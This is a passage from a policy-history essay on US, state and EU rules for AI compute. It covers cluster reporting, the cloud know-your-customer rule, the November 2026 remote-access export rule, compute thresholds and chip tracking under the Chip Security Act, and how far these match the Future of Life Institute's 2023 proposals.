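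The US rules came closest to FLI's proposal on monitoring data centers. The government would have learned from the reports where the largest clusters were, how powerful they were, and which companies planned the largest training runs. FLI also wanted governments to monitor how people used the compute, but a cluster's owner only had to report its capacity. The government would also have relied on companies to report honestly. The Defense Production Act allows inspections of premises and records, but BIS did not propose routine ones.

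The cloud rule's customer checks were narrower than those FLI proposed in some ways and broader in others. The rule covered cloud providers but not chip suppliers, and it required verification only for foreign customers. It did not make AI labs check the people who use their finished models, because typing questions into a chatbot is not renting a server to run software on. Because the rule originated in efforts to stop hackers, it applied to cloud customers of every size, whereas FLI was concerned with large amounts of compute.

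FLI had also worried about hardware accumulating unseen inside the United States. The cluster reports addressed this by requiring owners, rather than sellers, to report. An owner could hide a cluster by not reporting it, and without records from suppliers the government would have had little to check owners' reports against.

Neither the order's section on compute nor the September rule required chips that could alert regulators to unauthorized training. The rules did not require developers to get approval for training runs, so such chips would have had no list of approved runs to check against.

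### Whether FLI influenced the rules

The case that FLI influenced the rules is weakest for identity checks on cloud customers. Trump ordered these checks in January 2021, and Commerce asked for public comment that September, about a year and a half before FLI published its brief. When the Bureau of Industry and Security announced the January 2024 proposal, it said it had incorporated many of those comments. Biden's order added the AI training reports and the checks by foreign resellers. FLI could at most have encouraged the government to extend an existing policy to AI.

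Several other people had proposed that large training runs be reported. Whittlestone and colleagues recommended this, along with customer checks by compute providers, in their response to the UK's compute review. Egan and Heim published their scheme for the United States in the same month as the order. The brief gave no figure, so the threshold of 10²⁶ operations cannot have come from it.

FLI has a better claim to credit for the cluster reports. The Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023), published on 21 September, summarized one recommendation as "requiring registration for large accumulations of computational resources". That is closer than anything in the brief to what the order required less than six weeks later, and the two are very similar. On 24 October, FLI's president gave senators five policy recommendations in *Written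 Statement of Dr. Max Tegmark to the AI Insight Forum* (Tegmark, 2023). But the White House, not the Senate, was writing the order, and had probably almost finished it by then.

No US official is known to have credited the brief. FLI welcomed the order as "a major first step towards regulation" in its newsletter issue *Everyone's (Finally) Talking About AI Safety*, but did not claim any part in it. Advocacy groups usually advertise their successes, so this silence counts slightly against direct influence. In the same issue, FLI publicized an open letter calling for federal licensing of AI, which suggests that it did not think the order had met its demands. The footnotes to the September 2024 rule cite military contractors, technology companies and Epoch AI, but not FLI. This proves little, because an agency carrying out a presidential order doesn't need to say who first thought of the policy.

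FLI's pause letter may have had a more general effect, making the White House more willing to act on AI without affecting which rules it chose. In September 2023, FLI wrote that the letter had "kicked off the global conversation about AI risk". That gives FLI generous credit, but it isn't an absurd claim for a letter with more than 30,000 signatures. A historian would need drafts of the order or the recollections of the people who wrote it to find out whether the letter had this effect on the White House.

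## Repeal, and new controls on chips and cloud access, from 2025 to December 2026

President Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. Three days later he told agencies to review what they had done under it and to suspend or rescind anything that hindered American leadership in AI. The Commerce Department is not known to have finalized the September 2024 reporting rule.

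The cloud rule's identity checks rested on Trump's own order of January 2021, which the revocation did not affect. Commerce could have dropped the AI reports and finished the rest of the rule, but there is no sign that it did.

The Biden administration published a third rule, the AI Diffusion Rule, on 15 January 2025, five days before Trump took office. It would have set up a worldwide licensing system for AI chips that let close allies buy freely, gave most other countries a quota, and kept the existing restrictions on China and other countries under US arms embargoes. It would also have controlled exports of the parameters of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Industry and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that it would not enforce the rule, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote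 Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The guide covers the November 2026 rule that formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule. The Diffusion Rule made access to large amounts of compute conditional, as FLI had wanted, but the conditions mostly concerned where the chips were going and how well their owners guarded them.

### Where compute thresholds survived

The figure of 10²⁶ operations remained in use after the repeal of the order that introduced it. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, uses the figure to define a "frontier model". New York enacted a similar law, the RAISE Act, that December.

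SB 53 counts the computation used in the original training run and in the developer's later fine-tuning and other major modifications, but still leaves out experiments. The heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and send the state summaries of their assessments of risks from using models internally. All frontier developers must report serious safety incidents. The revenue test protects small companies better than a compute threshold alone, because it does not become stricter as training runs grow.

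The European Union's AI Act has a lower threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk", which its developer must assess and reduce. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will, so the notice can come before training is finished.

Of the remaining rules, these laws most resemble FLI's risk assessment. But they apply to developers who already have their chips, and neither California nor the EU requires suppliers to withhold compute until the assessment is complete. SB 53 carries a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which is small compared with the cost of a training run of that size.

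### The November 2026 rule on rented chips

Federal policy on compute had narrowed to China, and it did not move steadily in one direction. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* made it easier to sell certain chips to China by having BIS review license applications case by case instead of presuming it would deny them. Renting computing capacity remained easier than buying chips, because BIS had held since 2009, and reaffirmed in 2014, that selling such capacity over a network was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*.

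That changed on 19 November 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect. The rule gets around the old opinion by regulating the chip instead of the rental. Anyone who exports an advanced chip, or transfers it within or between foreign countries, needs a license if they know it will go to a data center that gives a large amount of computing power to certain customers. Those customers are companies headquartered in, or with an ultimate parent company in, China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. BIS reviews the applications case by case.

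The license requirement continues to apply after a chip is delivered. If a data center in Malaysia buys chips for local customers and two years later starts renting them to a Chinese company, the owner or operator then needs a license. According to Morrison Foerster, this is true even if the chip's current holder took no part in the original sale. The requirement also applies if the chip is inside a foreign-made server. Data centers that already served such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a license, or they risk losing access to future exports.

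#### How much computing power triggers the rule

The rule applies above 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP), the export-control measure of a chip's power. TPP is roughly a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives

$$989 \times 16 \approx 15{,}800\ \text{TPP}, \qquad \frac{12{,}000{,}000}{15{,}800} \approx 760\ \text{chips}.$$

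Biden's order had required owners to report clusters of about 100,000 H100s, so the new threshold is roughly 130 times lower. About 330 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips, which fit in five large server racks, would reach it.

At 40% of their peak speed, the threshold's 760 H100s could repeat the training of GPT-3 in about 12 days. Repeating GPT-4's training would take them more than two years, but with the better algorithms of 2026 they could match GPT-4 in about a month, even at the slowest of Barnett's rates of progress. The rule also covers running a finished model, for which 760 chips are plenty.

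TPP measures speed, so the rule doesn't account for how long a customer keeps the chips. A Chinese company that rented just under the limit for a year could perform nearly 10²⁵ operations, over 40% of the estimate for GPT-4, without anyone needing a license. Egan and Heim's scheme would have covered this slow accumulation because it counted total FLOP. BIS did address the more obvious way to stay below the limit, spreading the work over several buildings. The rule adds together "linked data centers", meaning facilities that share resources and balance their workloads as one system, but counts unconnected data centers separately.

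#### Who the customer is

For Chinese customers, the rule closes most of the rental gap that FLI pointed to in 2023. It also gives BIS the power to refuse access, which the 2023 and 2024 reporting rules lacked.

But the license requirement depends on the customer's nationality. Suppose a Chinese company and a French one each rent 5,000 H100s in the same data center in Malaysia. The Chinese company wants to train a translation model, and the French one wants to train a model that could help design viruses. The rule on serving foreign customers would require a license only for the chips rented to the Chinese company. It would not require either company to write the risk assessment that FLI proposed.

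The difference reflects BIS's purpose, which is to stop companies from "countries of concern" using American chips for models that support weapons development, espionage and cyberattacks. FLI worried about these abuses too, but also about accidents, which can happen as easily in an American laboratory as in a Chinese one.

The only exemption based on use is for commercial recommender systems, which choose products for online shoppers or posts for social media users. BIS considers them less of a threat to national security. The exemption will be hard to police because a data center can check who owns its customer more easily than what the customer is computing, and the same chips can run recommender systems and train language models.

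The rule requires customer checks on a scale perhaps similar to what FLI proposed. Data centers, chip exporters and foreign chip factories must investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect ownership or control by people in the listed countries. This duty covers more types of business than the abandoned cloud rule because it includes chip suppliers. It is narrower in what it requires, since a supplier mainly has to establish that a customer has no link to those countries and need not tell the government that a customer is training a very large model.

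A separate part of the rule requires a license to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk that someone will divert them. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt as long as the required reports are filed. These reports are monthly, according to Stan (2026) in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. They should show the government some of the hardware accumulating in those five countries, though FLI had complained about hardware accumulating in the United States. The exemption also favors American cloud companies over local competitors, which is a version of the old worry that permission systems protect large incumbents.

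#### Early effects and remaining gaps

The market reacted before BIS had processed many licenses. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) cites reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to halt shipments of AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, that data center operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips, and that banks had put related loans on hold. These accounts are early and second-hand, and the reactions may partly reflect temporary uncertainty. Morrison Foerster also considers some of BIS's statements about the legality of earlier rentals open to dispute, which gives companies a reason to be cautious about business they had thought lawful.

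A large gap remains inside the United States. Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies may still build data centers there and use them from abroad. The rule applies only when someone exports a chip or transfers it in a foreign country, so it doesn't cover chips that stay in the United States. Without the January 2024 cloud rule, American export policy is now stricter about Chinese customers who use chips in Malaysia than about those who use them in Texas. Under that rule, the government would at least have learned when a foreign customer rented American chips for a very large training run.

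FLI's influence is hard to see in any of this. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) calls the rule "a logical extension of existing controls", which began in October 2022, before FLI's brief. Its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), which uses the administration's new name for AI, credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with writing the rule. FLI identified the rental gap early, but the Financial Times had reported on it a month before the brief, and CSET analyzed it in detail a month after.

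### Tracking chips

Neither part of the November rule helps much against chip smuggling to China. Nanos and colleagues estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts, roughly the consumption of a million H100s, have ended up there. Part of their evidence comes from trade statistics. China reports importing 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending, because China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it shipped them. Taiwanese servers that pass through Malaysia therefore appear only in China's figures for this trade. The category includes ordinary servers, but average prices of $350,000 to $450,000 suggest that many contained AI chips.

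The statistics are good evidence of a large indirect trade, but weaker evidence of how much of it was illegal, because BIS had allowed some sales to China under license in 2026. The 1.5-gigawatt figure also depends on private data that outsiders cannot check, though even a much smaller figure would be well above the threshold for rented chips.

The main proposal for stopping this trade is the Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025 and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March 2026. The committee's version, as quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), would give the Commerce Department a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips that go abroad, so that it could reliably verify whether anyone had illegally diverted them. The mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure.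 Commerce would choose among options that include on-site audits, statements by the companies that hold the chips, and signals from the chips themselves.

The signal, or ping, is the most demanding option. A server at a known location sends the chip a challenge, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server measures how long the exchange takes. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives after *t* seconds puts the chip within a distance of

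$$d \le \frac{ct}{2},$$

where *c* is the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometers per second. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it is at most 1,500 kilometers away, too close to be in mainland China. A slow reply proves little, because a congested network can delay an honest chip. The method also fails if someone extracts the key and puts it in another device.

#### Whether tracking is feasible

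The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents chip companies including Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had responded to the technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this," according to a summary of the interview in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

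Foster's account is plausible, although he supports the bill, Nvidia put nothing in writing, and the company did not respond to the magazine's questions. In December 2025, Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, which lets customers monitor chips across their data centers and could indicate what country the chips are in. But a tool that customers choose to use is much easier to build than one that resists smugglers, and Nvidia would not say whether its technology could prevent smuggling.

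The industry's objection is also weaker against the bill as written than against the ping. An audit needs no new technology, and the committee's text limits Commerce to techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day the bill becomes law. That wording protects the companies, but it could also let Commerce settle for paperwork. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, points out that the bill calls the audits "periodic" and does not require them to be random. An owner who knows when the inspectors are coming can arrange for the right number of chips to be in the building. Shavit's calculations for catching forbidden training runs depended on inspectors choosing chips at random.

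#### Location and training

Chip tracking would detect something different from the firmware FLI proposed, which would alert regulators to "unauthorized large training runs". A location check can show that a chip is in Kuala Lumpur, but not whether it is training a model or forecasting the weather, how many other chips are working on the same job, or who is using it from another country. If 100,000 legally exported chips never left their approved data center, they would pass every location check even while carrying out the largest training run in history. Shavit's logs would give inspectors evidence about the model being trained.

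Location checks and training logs both need a chip that can prove its identity and firmware that its owner cannot secretly replace. A reliable record of where chips are would also supply part of the register on which Shavit's inspections rely. A government that had paid for location checks could therefore add training logs later at lower cost. The Chip Security Act would not require training logs, and its location requirement covers chips sent abroad, not those in American clusters.

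Foster wants to go further, and told MIT Technology Review that in the new year he would introduce a bill requiring a license to operate an advanced AI chip. A system would verify the license before the chip could connect. That would be closer to FLI's idea of authorization than anything in the Chip Security Act, but the license would not require approval of particular training runs unless the government added that condition.

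The Chip Security Act's supporters hoped to pass it as part of the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always approves. On 3 December 2026, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott backed including a group of bills restricting chip sales to China in the defense bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), which cites Politico. His support improved their chances, but as of 5 December it was not settled whether the final bill would include them.

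### Approval before release, and FLI's later positions

In 2026 US policymakers also returned to the idea of government approval for AI models, but at a later stage than in FLI's recommendation on compute. A June executive order called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. "The strongest AI bills yet", a December 2026 article in the AI policy publication Transformer, reviewed three major proposals in Congress. All three would let the government block dangerous models, and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released. None had become law by 4 December.

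Requiring approval at release has more in common with FLI's separate recommendation on outside audits than with its proposal on computing power. The release requirements would not stop a company from buying another 100,000 chips. A finished model is easier to assess, but by then the developer has already used the compute, may be using the model internally, and has parameters that a thief could copy. One of the three proposals, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, would also apply earlier in development by letting the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

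FLI's leadership had become more specific about compute and much stricter. In March 2025 its executive director, Anthony Aguirre, published *Keep the Future Human*, an essay proposing hard caps of 10²⁷ FLOP for training a model and 10²⁰ FLOP/s for running one, enforced partly by security features in chips. The training cap is ten times the threshold in Biden's order and about 45 times the estimate for GPT-4. Under Aguirre's caps, a good risk assessment would no longer be enough to justify a larger run.

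In October 2025, FLI organized a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support. The statement contains no compute threshold. Anyone enforcing such a ban would still need to find large training runs, including those inside the United States, and the federal rules of 2026 barely address that task.
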